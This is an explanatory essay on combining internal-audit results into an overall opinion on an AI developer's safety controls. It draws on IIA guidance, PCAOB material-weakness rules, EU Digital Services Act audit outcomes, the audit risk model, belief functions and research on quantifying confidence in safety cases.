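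Under ISAE 3000, an auditor reporting on only part of a subject should consider whether the company is leaving out more significant activities with less favourable results. The example developer's auditors cannot know whether G would have produced bad results, but they can establish how significant it is. The chief audit executive should therefore ask the board in January to approve each unit's share of the risk, together with the audit plan. If management refuses access to a unit later in the year, it will be too late to argue that the unit never mattered much.

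## Combining engagement results into one rating

By the end of December, the example developer's chief audit executive has ratings for seven units but none for unit G, because management refused the auditors access. Four units are satisfactory, two need improvement and one is unsatisfactory. The board wants one overall rating, which could be any of the three grades depending on how the chief audit executive combines the seven ratings.

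### From findings to an engagement conclusion

Auditors start combining evidence within each engagement, where they rate every finding high, medium or low. The Institute of Internal Auditors suggests definitions for these grades. A high finding exposes the organisation to an unacceptable risk, such as a probable breach of the law or a serious breakdown in operations. A medium finding is a moderate exposure that could become high if nobody deals with it, and a low finding is minor or isolated.

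In one example from the guide, staff at a company often skipped a check that compares each supplier's invoice with the order and the delivery record, because it slowed them down. The guide suggests rating this finding high even if no money has been lost, because skipping the check makes mistakes and fraud more likely. By the same reasoning, if engineers at the example developer skipped a required review before changing a classifier, auditors could rate the finding high even if no dangerous answer had got through.

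To reach the engagement conclusion, auditors weigh all the findings together, considering how many there are, how serious each one is and how widespread the problems are. A single major security vulnerability can outweigh many low-severity findings. Auditors also look for compensating controls, which are other controls that reduce the same risk.

To keep ratings consistent, the guide recommends that the chief audit executive decide in advance which findings make an activity unsatisfactory and explain the thresholds to the board and senior management. A manager who receives a bad rating can then compare the findings with a known threshold and is less likely to take the rating personally.

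The thresholds still leave auditors considerable discretion. In one of the guide's sample thresholds, a single high finding is enough for "unsatisfactory". Yet in a worked example, auditors reviewing a company's IT changes report one high and two low findings and conclude "needs improvement". Poor testing had already caused a major incident, but the basic framework was in place. According to the guide, one high and two medium findings should lead to "unsatisfactory" or at best "needs improvement", depending on context.

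Suppose the example developer rates a unit "unsatisfactory" if it has two high findings, and "needs improvement" if it has one high or two medium findings. These thresholds produce the ratings its auditors gave. Under the guide's stricter sample threshold, unit A (capability evaluation) would be unsatisfactory as well as unit C (monitoring after release). Unit D (incident response) probably would be too, because the sample also counts several medium findings in combination. The ratings would change even though the company's controls were the same, so the board should approve the thresholds in January, before anyone knows which units they will affect.

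The guide also lets auditors leave some low-risk issues out of the formal report and mention them to management informally. That keeps reports short, but if three teams each leave out a small gap in the same control, the chief audit executive may never learn that all three found one. A shared log of unreported issues would solve this with little effort.

### Themes that recur across audits

The chief audit executive next has to compare the engagements. The Institute of Internal Auditors recommends periodically collecting findings and checking whether several share a cause or show a trend across business units or over time. This review may lead to a conclusion about one theme or the whole organisation, often rated on the same scale as single engagements.

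In one of the guide's two examples, five engagements covering finance, human resources and IT all show that nobody properly restricts or reviews staff access rights. The chief audit executive rates the whole enterprise "needs improvement" because the problem poses a moderate risk to information security. In the other, three engagements at the retail bank with weak data privacy lead to an "unsatisfactory" rating because the findings are repeatedly high-risk and the exposure exceeds what the bank is willing to tolerate.

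The example with five audits that found the same problem received a better overall rating than the example with three. The number of audits affected shows how far a problem has spread, but the rating also depends on how much harm the problem could do and how much risk the board has accepted. Neither example includes a formula for turning findings into a rating.

Suppose one of the example developer's two high findings in unit C is that the logging system drops much of the traffic from business customers, so misuse in the dropped traffic raises no alert. The other is that alerts wait days for a reviewer. In unit D, one medium finding is that investigators cannot reconstruct incidents because the logs are incomplete, and the other is that on-call staff cannot suspend a large customer's account without an executive's approval.

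Two of these four findings have the same cause, the logging system. Counting them separately overstates the number of faults, and one repair would fix both. But the shared cause also makes the fault more dangerous than a count of findings would show, because the company would lose the ability to detect an attack and the ability to investigate it at the same time.

### Four rules for the example developer

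A chief audit executive who wanted a formula could choose from several simple ones. If satisfactory counts as 3, needs improvement as 2 and unsatisfactory as 1, the seven ratings from A to F and H become 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3.

| Rule | Calculation | Overall rating | What the board could not tell from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst result | Lowest score is 1 | Unsatisfactory | Whether one unit failed or all seven |
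| Mean | 17 ÷ 7 = 2.43, nearest to 2 | Needs improvement | Whether any unit failed |
| Majority | Four of seven score 3 | Satisfactory | How bad the other three are |
| Median | The middle score is 3 | Satisfactory | How bad the lowest three are |

Taking the mean assumes, without justification, that the three grades are evenly spaced. Their definitions put them in order but don't make the step from unsatisfactory to needs improvement the same size as the step from needs improvement to satisfactory. Scoring the grades 1, 2 and 5 would keep the same order. The total would then be 25 and the mean 3.57, which is nearer to 5 than to 2, so the company's overall rating would become satisfactory even though no engagement's grade had changed.

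The mean also lets good results offset bad ones. A company with three satisfactory units and four that need improvement would have the same total of 17, although none of its units had failed. And the result depends on where the auditors draw the boundaries between units. If they had split release decisions and model-weight security into two audits each, and all four had been satisfactory, the mean would have been 23 ÷ 9, or 2.56, which rounds up to satisfactory. Weighting each unit by its share of the risk would reduce this problem, but the mean would still treat the grades as evenly spaced.

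The majority and the median use only the order of the grades, so relabelling does not affect them, but they can hide failures in individual units. Under the stricter threshold from the guide, units A, C and D would all be unsatisfactory, yet both rules would still return "satisfactory". A developer could therefore pass with no working evaluation, monitoring or incident response, as long as the other four units were satisfactory.

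Under the worst-result rule, a failure always shows in the overall rating, but one failed unit lowers that rating as much as seven would. Managers get no credit for repairing six units out of seven, and everyone involved has a reason to argue for raising the last bad rating by one grade. Auditing more units also makes a bad overall result more likely, which gives management a reason to prefer a short audit plan.

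If unit G were unsatisfactory, the mean would drop to 2.25, no grade would have a majority, and the median would fall between two grades. If it were satisfactory, the mean would be 2.5, halfway between two grades. Only the worst-result rule gives the same rating in every case, and that is only because unit C has already failed.

One solution is to publish more than one rating. IIA Belgium's *Navigating Internal Audit Opinions and Ratings in Today's High-Stakes Environment* compares three options for an audit that covers several areas. A combined rating is simple but may hide weaknesses in particular areas, while separate ratings keep the detail but can fragment the report. An overall rating supported by component ratings can provide both simplicity and detail, but may confuse readers if the auditors do not explain how the levels relate. Some audit teams also attach a confidence level, such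 as "medium risk with low confidence". That would suit unit F (model-weight security), where the satisfactory rating is based on an outside assessor's work.

The standards have good reason to leave the last step to judgement, because none of the four rules accounts for how the units depend on each other. An auditor can recognise that a fault in monitoring undermines incident response, but a formula based only on the seven grades leaves this out. However, pressure is more likely to change a judgement than a calculated result. A reasonable compromise would be to agree on a rule in January, use it to produce a provisional rating, and require the chief audit executive to explain in writing any departure from it.

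### How small weaknesses add up

Financial auditors have a more developed test for combining weaknesses. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, sets it out in Auditing Standard 2201, its standard for audits of a company's internal control over financial reporting. Under the standard, a material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or promptly detect a material misstatement in its accounts. "Material" means, roughly, large or important enough to matter to investors.

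Two features of this test would help a safety auditor. First, severity depends on what could go wrong, so an auditor can find a material weakness even when the accounts contain no error. Second, the auditor has to assess deficiencies together if they affect the same account, disclosure or part of the control system. Suppose a misstatement of $5 million would be material, and a company has three gaps in its controls over revenue, each of which could let through a $2 million error. No single gap could cause a material misstatement, but if all three errors could occur in the same year and in the same direction, revenue could be wrong by $6 million.

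Compensating controls count only if they are precise enough to catch a material error. A finance director who glances at total revenue every quarter might notice an error of $50 million but not one of $6 million, so the company would still have a material weakness.

A risk pathway is the natural equivalent of an account for an AI developer. The cyberattack pathway runs through five of the example developer's units: capability evaluation (A), release decisions (E), classifiers (B), monitoring (C) and incident response (D). Three of the five have findings.

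The satisfactory ratings along the pathway are also less reassuring than they seem. The people in unit E may follow an excellent process, but they base their decisions on unit A's evaluations, which have a high finding. Unit B's classifiers cannot compensate for poor monitoring, because monitoring is meant to catch what the classifiers miss. Incident response cannot compensate either, since the team can only respond to attacks that somebody has detected. An auditor applying the PCAOB's reasoning would probably conclude that the weaknesses on this pathway add up to a serious one, even without the second high finding in unit C.

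The financial audit test does not transfer perfectly to AI safety. Accountants can add up three $2 million misstatements, but there is no common unit for adding a weak evaluation to a slow review of alerts. Probability methods can partly help by estimating how likely several controls are to fail together. The materiality threshold also needs a substitute, and the obvious candidate is the risk limits that the board approved in January.

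If a company has even one material weakness, the PCAOB requires the auditor to issue an adverse opinion, stating that the controls were not effective. Auditors apply this worst-result rule only after combining the deficiencies and judging how serious they are together, so a group of moderate deficiencies can trigger an adverse opinion but a single trivial one cannot. A European scheme with a similar rule shows how much the order of these steps matters.

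### The written rule in the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audits cover dozens of obligations, from explaining why a post was removed to assessing "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content and harm to minors. They are the closest practice in this area to an annual overall audit opinion with a published method of combining results.

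The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out that method. For each obligation, the auditor reaches one of these conclusions with reasonable assurance:

- **Positive:** the platform complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the platform complied, but the auditor has remarks on the benchmarks it used or recommends improvements that do not change the conclusion.
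- **Negative:** the platform did not comply.

The overall opinion then follows mechanically from the individual conclusions. It is positive only if every conclusion is positive. If at least one conclusion has comments and none is negative, the opinion is positive with comments. A negative conclusion on any obligation makes the overall opinion negative.

The auditor does use judgement earlier, when setting a materiality threshold for each obligation before testing. Errors or deviations beyond that threshold would reasonably affect the result "individually or aggregated", so several small lapses under one obligation can add up to a negative conclusion, much as they would under the PCAOB's test. But once the auditor has reached a conclusion on each obligation, all obligations count equally, so a platform that sends notices late gets the same overall opinion as one that ignores its systemic risks.

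If auditors cannot reach a conclusion on an obligation with reasonable assurance, the regulation requires them to explain why, but its rule for the overall opinion does not cover such obligations. Auditors have handled these cases inconsistently. Unit G poses the same difficulty.

### The published opinions

In the first year, 18 of the 19 audited services received negative reports, according to *From regulation to reality*, an article in the Dutch professional magazine Compact. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* also reports only one exception, Wikipedia. A chart in KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) puts the negative share at 84 per cent, which would be 16 of 19. KPMG also mentions disclaimers, in which the auditor declines to give an opinion, and the sources may count these differently.

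In the second year, 23 services published reports and 19 received negative opinions. Temu and XNXX.com had not published theirs by December 2025. The table uses Compact's count for 2024 and KPMG's for 2025.

| Service | Overall opinion, 2024 | Overall opinion, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Not negative | Negative |
| Snapchat | Negative | Positive with comments |
| X | Negative | Negative |
| Facebook and Instagram | Negative | No overall opinion |
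| The other 14 services from the first year, including AliExpress and TikTok | Negative | Negative |
| Stripchat | Not yet audited | Positive |
| Pornhub and two other new services | Not yet audited | Negative |

The reports on Snapchat, Stripchat and Pornhub did not state overall opinions, so KPMG, which itself carries out some audits of this kind, inferred them from the conclusions on individual obligations. Both favourable results in 2025 therefore depend on KPMG's reading of the rule.

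From 2024 to 2025, the share of positive conclusions on individual obligations rose from 72 to 79 per cent, and the share of negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent. The share of negative overall opinions in KPMG's charts barely changed, from 84 to 83 per cent, so a board or regulator who followed only the overall opinions would have missed most of the improvement in compliance.

Google (2025) makes the same complaint about its own audit. Its auditor, EY, found that Google's services complied in all material respects with 331 obligations, or 94 per cent of those audited, yet every service received a negative overall opinion. Google argues that this "binary standard" prevents an accurate view, and that a negative conclusion may concern only how a company documents its compliance. Google has an interest in saying so, but the arithmetic supports it. A service with 70 obligations and an independent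 94 per cent chance of meeting each one would have only about a 1 per cent chance of avoiding a negative opinion.

Auditors have tried to restore some of the detail that a one-word conclusion leaves out. The audit report that Google (2025) published for its Play store divides negative conclusions into full non-compliance, partial compliance, and partial compliance that the company has since remedied. Compact notes that "negative" covers both adverse opinions and qualified ones, in which the auditor is satisfied apart from stated exceptions. A reader who sees only the word "negative" cannot tell which opinion the auditor gave.

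Readers can also learn little from the negative label about the duties that matter most. In 2025, platforms most often failed Article 16(5), which requires them to tell people promptly what happened to their reports of illegal content and how to challenge the decision. Auditors reached negative conclusions on it in 43 per cent of reports, compared with between 5 and 9 per cent for the open-ended duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Auditors can check whether a notice was sent on time, but it is much harder to prove that a risk assessment was inadequate. A rating set by the worst result across both kinds of duty will tend to reflect whichever kind is easier to fail.

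According to KPMG, X's auditor reached no negative conclusion on any obligation in 2025 but still issued a negative overall opinion, because the European Commission had so many investigations open. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram faced the same problem and gave no overall opinion. Neither outcome follows from the regulation's wording. Auditors reached different results under a rule that looks purely mechanical once some of the inputs were missing.

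### Refusals to conclude on systemic risk

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act are the part of the scheme closest to AI safety management. They require platforms to identify and assess the serious risks from their services each year and take effective measures to reduce them. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports from the first year and found that auditors mostly checked procedures. They looked at whether a platform had a documented process, whether each risk had a corresponding measure, and whether the paperwork matched the law.

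Most platforms received positive conclusions, with or without comments. Among other duties, platforms must assess the risks of any new feature likely to have a "critical impact" before they launch it. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but did not say that a particular feature should have been assessed. To say so, they would have needed their own threshold for a critical impact. A safety auditor would also have to choose between recommending a clearer policy and setting their own threshold for how large a model update must be to need new tests.

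In the first year, auditors gave no conclusion on these duties for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, all of which the European Commission was investigating. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG, had published a position paper advising auditors in many cases not to conclude on an obligation under investigation, because the Commission might hold important evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. He notes that another researcher, Daniel Holznagel, doubts that the refusals have a legal basis.

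The auditors' stated reason has some merit, because missing evidence can make a conclusion unreliable. But auditors of large companies almost never have all the evidence, and the regulation requires reasonable assurance, not certainty. If auditors withdraw whenever a regulator becomes concerned, boards and the public get no opinion when they have the most reason to want one.

FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first year, did not follow the coalition's advice. It was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on the systemic-risk duties. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. It also criticised X's policy of leaving more borderline posts online but showing them to fewer people. X had treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk, while FTI expected it to consider whether the policy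 might also create risk.

X declined to follow the recommendations, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the coalition, and BDO withheld conclusions on the matters under investigation. Companies may have legitimate reasons to change auditors, and some EU audit rules require it. Still, of the 19 platforms with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. Albert sees this episode as a possible sign of "audit capture".

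Auditors continued to withhold some conclusions in 2025. KPMG's figures show that they were unable to conclude for 17 or 18 per cent of platforms on each of the three open-ended duties in Articles 34 and 35. On the duty to keep supporting documents, which is easy to check, they reached positive conclusions in 87 per cent of cases.

The third round was still incomplete on December 1, 2026, when Scott and Jahangir (2026) examined it in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. FTI had again rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors, rejecting the company's argument that site-wide age checks would drive people to less safe alternatives. At least one auditor was therefore still willing to disagree with a client on the substance of its safety measures, though the client had not changed its position after the first negative conclusion.

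The rule will soon apply to ChatGPT. The European Commission designated it a very large search engine on August 31, 2026, and it has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Under the Commission's timetable for a first audit, the audited period begins four months after notification, and the auditor must finish the report within a year of the period's start, or around the start of 2028. The audit will cover only ChatGPT's duties as a service in the EU, but people could easily mistake a negative result for an opinion on how OpenAI manages safety as a company.

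### Rating risks instead of activities

Norman Marks, who led internal audit at the American oil refiner Tosco, would instead base the overall opinion on whether "the risks that matter" to the organisation's objectives are at the desired levels. He helped to write the Institute of Internal Auditors' 2009 guide on opinions but now has reservations about its grading system. In an article for First Reference, he argues that chief audit executives should give an overall opinion every year, because a board that receives only separate reports has to guess whether a deficiency in one area makes the whole system deficient.

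This changes how the auditors plan their work. Marks starts with the annual opinion and designs the audit plan to gather the information needed to form it. He also uses what he learns from talking to managers and spending time in the business. He prefers a positive statement about the state of controls to a list of problems that leaves directors to work out what the auditor thinks.

At Tosco, he told the audit committee that controls over financial reporting were fine but controls over some operational risks were not. He praised a refinery in New Jersey and pointed out problems at one in California. An average rating for the two refineries would have been useless to the committee, which needed to know where to act.

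Applied to the example developer, this approach replaces seven unit ratings with conclusions on the main risks in its register.

| Risk | Main units | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| An outside user carries out a catastrophic cyberattack with the model's help | A, B, C, D, E | Above the board's limit, because the company may neither detect misuse nor contain it |
| Someone steals the model weights | F, G | Outside access within the limit, on the outside assessor's evidence; access by staff unknown |
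| Staff misuse an unreleased model | G, H | No conclusion, because management refused access |

A conclusion for each risk is more useful to the directors than "four satisfactory, two needs improvement, one unsatisfactory". They can see which risk exceeds their limits and that the refusal of access affects two of the three risks. The satisfactory ratings for units B and E no longer offset the failure in C, because all three results are now part of one conclusion about one risk.

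The Institute of Internal Auditors is closer to this view than its activity ratings suggest. It tells auditors in its guide to relate each conclusion to the organisation's objectives, and the retail bank was rated unsatisfactory because its exposure exceeded what the organisation would tolerate. Rating activities has practical advantages. Each unit has a manager who must fix the findings, one team can finish the audit in a few weeks, and the board can compare the same unit from year to year. No single manager is responsible for the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack, so if that risk received a bad rating, five managers could each wait for the others to act.

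Marks's method also depends more on the risk register. Auditors using it won't form a conclusion on a risk that nobody has listed, whereas auditors who examine a whole activity may find a danger they were not looking for. His use of informal impressions is another weakness at an AI developer, where a sceptical regulator would want to see the evidence behind a favourable opinion.

The chief audit executive can report on both units and risks. The standards require a conclusion for every assurance engagement, so managers can use the unit ratings to see what to repair. The overall opinion can then address the risks, because the board asked in January whether the framework was adequate to keep them within the board's limits. If one major risk was above its limit, the framework was not adequate, however many other risks were under control. The worst-result rule is right for this question, as long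 as the auditors apply it to risks whose importance the board has already agreed. The example developer's overall rating should therefore be unsatisfactory, and getting access to unit G could not improve it.

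## Combining evidence with probabilities

The example developer's unsatisfactory rating is based on treating every engagement conclusion as correct, but auditors may test an unrepresentative sample of records, misread a technical result, or miss a problem that a manager hid from them. A chief audit executive can use probabilities to estimate how such errors add up in an overall opinion and how likely several safety controls are to fail together. The probabilities used here for the example developer are invented and only show how the methods work.

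### The chance that every conclusion is right

Suppose each of the seven engagement conclusions is 95 per cent likely to be right, and errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one audit makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all seven are right is then 0.95⁷, or about 70 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident in all seven together, the auditors would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each.

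Errors in audits of the same company are seldom independent, because one team may carry out several of the audits or repeat the same misunderstanding in each. If each of seven audits has a 5 per cent chance of error and the auditors assume nothing about independence, they can guarantee only a 65 per cent chance that all seven conclusions are right. This is the worst case, in which no two errors coincide and the chances of error add up to 35 per cent. At the other extreme, a single misunderstanding makes all seven conclusions wrong or none of them. The chance that all are right then rises to 95 per cent, but in the remaining 5 per cent of cases the board has no correct conclusion.

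This problem affects a favourable overall opinion more than an unfavourable one. The auditors need to be right about every major risk to say that all of them are within the board's limits. The example developer's unsatisfactory rating depends only on the conclusion that the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack is above the limit, so it would stay the same if the auditors were wrong about staff reporting channels (unit H).

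### The audit risk model

Financial auditors have a formula for the chance of missing a serious error, which Accounting Simplified's *Audit Risk Model* gives as:

Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200*, published by the International Federation of Accountants, defines the terms. Audit risk is the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. The three factors are:

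- inherent risk, the susceptibility of an item in the accounts to a material misstatement before considering any controls;
- control risk, the risk that the company's controls will not prevent the misstatement, or detect and correct it in time;
- detection risk, the risk that the auditor's own procedures will miss it.

Auditors can use the formula to decide how much testing to do. Suppose they will accept an audit risk of 5 per cent and estimate inherent risk at 80 per cent and control risk at 50 per cent. Inherent risk multiplied by control risk is 40 per cent, so detection risk can be no higher than 12.5 per cent. If it turns out that the controls don't work at all, control risk rises to 100 per cent and the acceptable detection risk falls to 6.25 per cent, so the auditors have to test more or use better tests.

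At an AI developer, the equivalent of a misstatement might be a report's false claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Inherent risk would be the chance that the evaluation team makes this mistake, control risk the chance that the company's internal reviewers miss it, and detection risk the chance that the auditors miss it too.

The model has several weaknesses even in finance. Its result is no more precise than the three judgements it multiplies. IFAC treats the assessment of these risks as a matter of professional judgement, not precise measurement, and lets auditors work without the formula.

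The product also differs from the probability that a favourable report is wrong. Suppose inherent and control risk are both 100 per cent, so a serious error certainly exists, and the auditors' tests have a 5 per cent chance of missing it. The formula gives an audit risk of 5 per cent, which looks acceptable, but if the tests find nothing and the auditors report favourably, their report is certain to be wrong.

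Another difficulty is that one piece of evidence often bears on several questions. Srivastava (1996), in *An Expert System Approach to Audit Planning and Evaluation*, points out that the 1983 American auditing standard used a simple structure for evidence, while real audit evidence generally forms a network. At the example developer, the same incomplete logs are evidence about both monitoring and incident response, and the formula cannot represent this connection. The formula also helps little with the last step because, according to *Audit Risk Formula with Mixed Evidence*, the auditor uses professional judgement to combine the results for the accounts as a whole.

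The *ISA 315 (Revised 2019) First-Time Implementation Guide* from XRB, New Zealand's standard-setter, explains that auditors must now assess inherent risk and control risk separately, although they could previously assess them together. Separate assessments make it easier to see whether an auditor thinks the activity is safe in itself or is relying on the controls. The distinction would be valuable at an AI developer, where a model that cannot help with an attack needs much less protection than one that can.

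Audit risk excludes the chance that an auditor wrongly criticises accurate accounts, a chance IFAC calls "ordinarily insignificant". That may be fair in accounting, where a company can produce more records to correct the auditor's mistake. A safety auditor should be slower to assume that the chance is insignificant, because a wrongly unfavourable opinion could delay a release for months and the evidence to correct it might not exist.

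### Controls in sequence

Probabilities are more useful for following a risk through a series of controls. Take 1,000 attempts to misuse the example developer's model:

1. Classifiers stop 90 per cent of them, so 100 attempts get past.
2. Monitoring detects 80 per cent of those, which leaves 20 undetected.
3. The incident team contains 90 per cent of the 80 detected attempts, so another 8 get through.

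In total, 28 attempts succeed, or 2.8 per cent. An auditor who multiplied the three failure rates (10, 20 and 10 per cent) would wrongly get 0.2 per cent, because multiplying them treats incident response as a backup for monitoring.

The 2.8 per cent figure assumes that nothing disables all the controls at once. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a shared fault that does, such as a software setting that exempts all traffic from both scanning and logging. The proportion getting through becomes 5 per cent plus 95 per cent of 2.8 per cent, or about 7.7 per cent, and almost two thirds of that comes from the shared fault.

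It also changes which repairs are worth making. Improving the classifiers to stop 99 per cent of attempts would reduce the overall figure from 7.7 to about 5.3 per cent. Halving the chance of the shared fault instead would reduce it to about 5.2 per cent.

Separate audits can easily miss a fault that affects several controls at once. If different teams test the classifiers, monitoring and incident response at different times, each could measure its own control accurately and report a good result. But no team is responsible for checking whether the three controls depend on the same software, staff or supplier, so the chief audit executive has to assign that work. It could be a short, separate engagement in which auditors list what the controls on each risk pathway have in common, then test what happens when a shared part fails.

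A shared fault can be serious without disabling every safeguard. If a faulty logging system cut the example developer's detection rate from 80 to 40 per cent and its containment rate from 90 to 50 per cent, 8 per cent of attempts would succeed even with the classifiers working normally.

These percentages are success rates per attempt, but the board cares about the risk of a catastrophe, and a determined attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 2.8 per cent chance of success, the attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. The real figure could be lower if the company banned the attacker after the third attempt, or much higher if the attacker learned from each failure.

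### Missing evidence and contrary evidence

The auditors have no evidence about unit G, which covers internal use of unreleased models, because management refused access. If pressed for a probability that the unit's controls work, they might say 50 per cent. An audit team that spent three months in the unit and found evenly balanced evidence might also say 50 per cent, so the board could not tell from the number alone whether the auditors had examined the unit.

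Belief functions keep them apart by having the auditor divide a total of 1 among evidence for a claim, evidence against it and an undecided remainder. For unit G, the whole amount is undecided. *The Belief-Function Approach to Aggregating Audit Evidence* describes how, in 1992, Rajendra Srivastava and Glenn Shafer discussed the problems of treating audit risk as a probability and derived formulas for it from belief functions instead.

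Suppose one source supports, with a strength of 0.6, the claim that the classifiers work, and leaves 0.4 undecided. A second, independent source has a strength of 0.5. The combined result depends on whether the second source supports or opposes the claim.

| Evidence | For | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First source alone | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Combined with a second source that supports the claim | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
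| Combined with a second source that counts against it | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

When the sources agree, the combined undecided share is the product of their undecided shares, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The remaining 0.8 supports the claim.

When they disagree, 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, of the total is assigned to a contradiction, since the claim cannot be both true and false. The usual method, Dempster's rule, discards this part. This leaves 0.3 for the claim, 0.2 against it and 0.2 undecided, and dividing each by 0.7 makes them add up to 1 again. The table shows rounded results.

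The method also measures plausibility, which is 1 minus the evidence against a claim. In Srivastava and Shafer's interpretation, audit risk is the plausibility that a material error exists. Before any work begins, that plausibility can be 1 because there is no evidence against an error, even though nobody has found a sign of one. The same is true of unit G, where a failure is entirely plausible but the auditors have no evidence that one has happened.

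Dempster's rule discards contradictions, which can hide the most important fact about the evidence, that the sources disagree. In a standard type of counterexample, one investigator is 99 per cent sure that a classifier fault caused an incident and gives 1 per cent to a logging fault. A second is 99 per cent sure that the cause was a stolen account and also gives 1 per cent to a logging fault. The rule discards everything on which they disagree, and the result is that a logging fault was certainly to blame. A sensible auditor would instead find out why the investigators disagreed.

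The rule also assumes that sources are independent, so it would overstate the support from two assurers who had relied on the same logs. Someone still has to decide that a source deserves 0.6. The three categories are probably more useful to a board than the arithmetic.

### Tests of quantified confidence

Engineers have faced a similar problem with safety cases, which are written arguments that support one main claim with smaller claims, each with its own evidence. The main claim depends on the smaller claims much as an overall audit opinion depends on separate engagements. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in the main claim from confidence in the smaller claims.

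*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve of these techniques for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each claim depends on others. Six used belief functions or related methods, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each technique's published example and then changed it to see whether the results still made sense. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. Two others had no worked example they could reproduce, and the last one's example was unsuitable for the test.

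One test used an argument extended to cover 21 hazards. With good evidence for every hazard, a belief-function technique gave the safety claim a score of 0.801. When the evidence for one hazard was replaced with evidence that was almost entirely unfavourable, the score fell only to 0.765. The technique still rated the argument acceptable, even though one hazard was apparently uncontrolled.

Next, they merged 19 of the well-controlled hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence about it. The score dropped to 0.079 and the argument became unacceptable. The mean of the example developer's unit ratings had the same weakness.

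Another technique used a Bayesian network. Its published example assumed 85 per cent confidence that the list of hazards was complete, which produced about 89 per cent confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the list to 0.1 per cent, confidence in safety fell only to 86 per cent. Someone who believed the engineers had almost certainly missed a hazard would be unlikely to have that much confidence in safety.

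A third counterexample should concern anyone who audits with checklists. One technique included a question about whether information existed on the competence of the people who compiled the hazard records. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers with a long, well-documented history of incompetence. Because this information existed, the answer was yes, which increased confidence in the engineers' work even though the documents showed they were incompetent.

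They found little evidence in favour of the techniques. In one experiment, 31 master's students assessed arguments, but the researchers seem to have used the same answers to set up the technique and to test it. In a survey, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that another technique would lead to more accurate assessments, but the survey did not test whether it did. None of the proposals identified a trustworthy source for the input probabilities.

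Graydon and Holloway suggested three tests for future work. Different people applying a technique to the same argument should get similar results, and reasonable differences in how they write the argument should not change the answer much. Over time, systems with higher confidence scores should have fewer accidents. Until strong evidence supported a technique, they saw no plausible justification for using it to decide which critical systems to deploy.

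### The replies

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method in which assessors check the logic and evidence of a safety case before they calculate probabilities. An early statement of the method, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), described confidence as a "weakest link" phenomenon and recommended roughly equal, high confidence in every claim. Bloomfield and Rushby reply to Graydon and Holloway in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025).

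They argue that most of the counterexamples could not arise under their method. Assessors would see the bad evidence for the one hazard, reject the claim that it was under control, and stop until somebody had corrected the case. A high average could not hide the problem because nobody would have calculated one yet. This answers the masking problem well, and auditors can copy it by settling unfavourable findings before they combine anything. But the method leaves the crucial decision to the assessors' judgement, so the calculation can only refine a case they have already accepted.

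Bloomfield and Rushby also no longer recommend their own earlier formulas for general use, because these gave almost any large argument very low confidence. They now choose a formula based on how the parts of an argument relate. Their example has three claims, with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| How the claims relate | Calculation | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, but all must be true | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
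| Independent, and all must be true | Multiply the confidences | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply 0.9 by revised figures of 0.89 and 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the problem | Average | 0.85 |
| They largely repeat the same evidence | Take the highest | 0.90 |
| Independent checks remove different doubts about the same claim | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

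The choice of formula matters far more than small errors in the three inputs. The formula in the last row might be justified when two teams independently test the same classifiers, but not when separate audits cover classifiers, monitoring and incident response, because those audits check different things. An auditor who confused the two situations could report near certainty when the evidence supports only 55 per cent confidence.

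Even the new method can give odd results. In one example, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and a different kind of analysis gives 90 per cent. If the two are independent, they combine to 99.5 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 90 per cent, their confidence that the checks are independent and sufficiently different, and get 89.5 per cent. That is lower than the 95 per cent from testing alone, so the second check has reduced confidence without finding anything wrong. Their rule for overlapping evidence would have kept the figure at 95 per cent or above.

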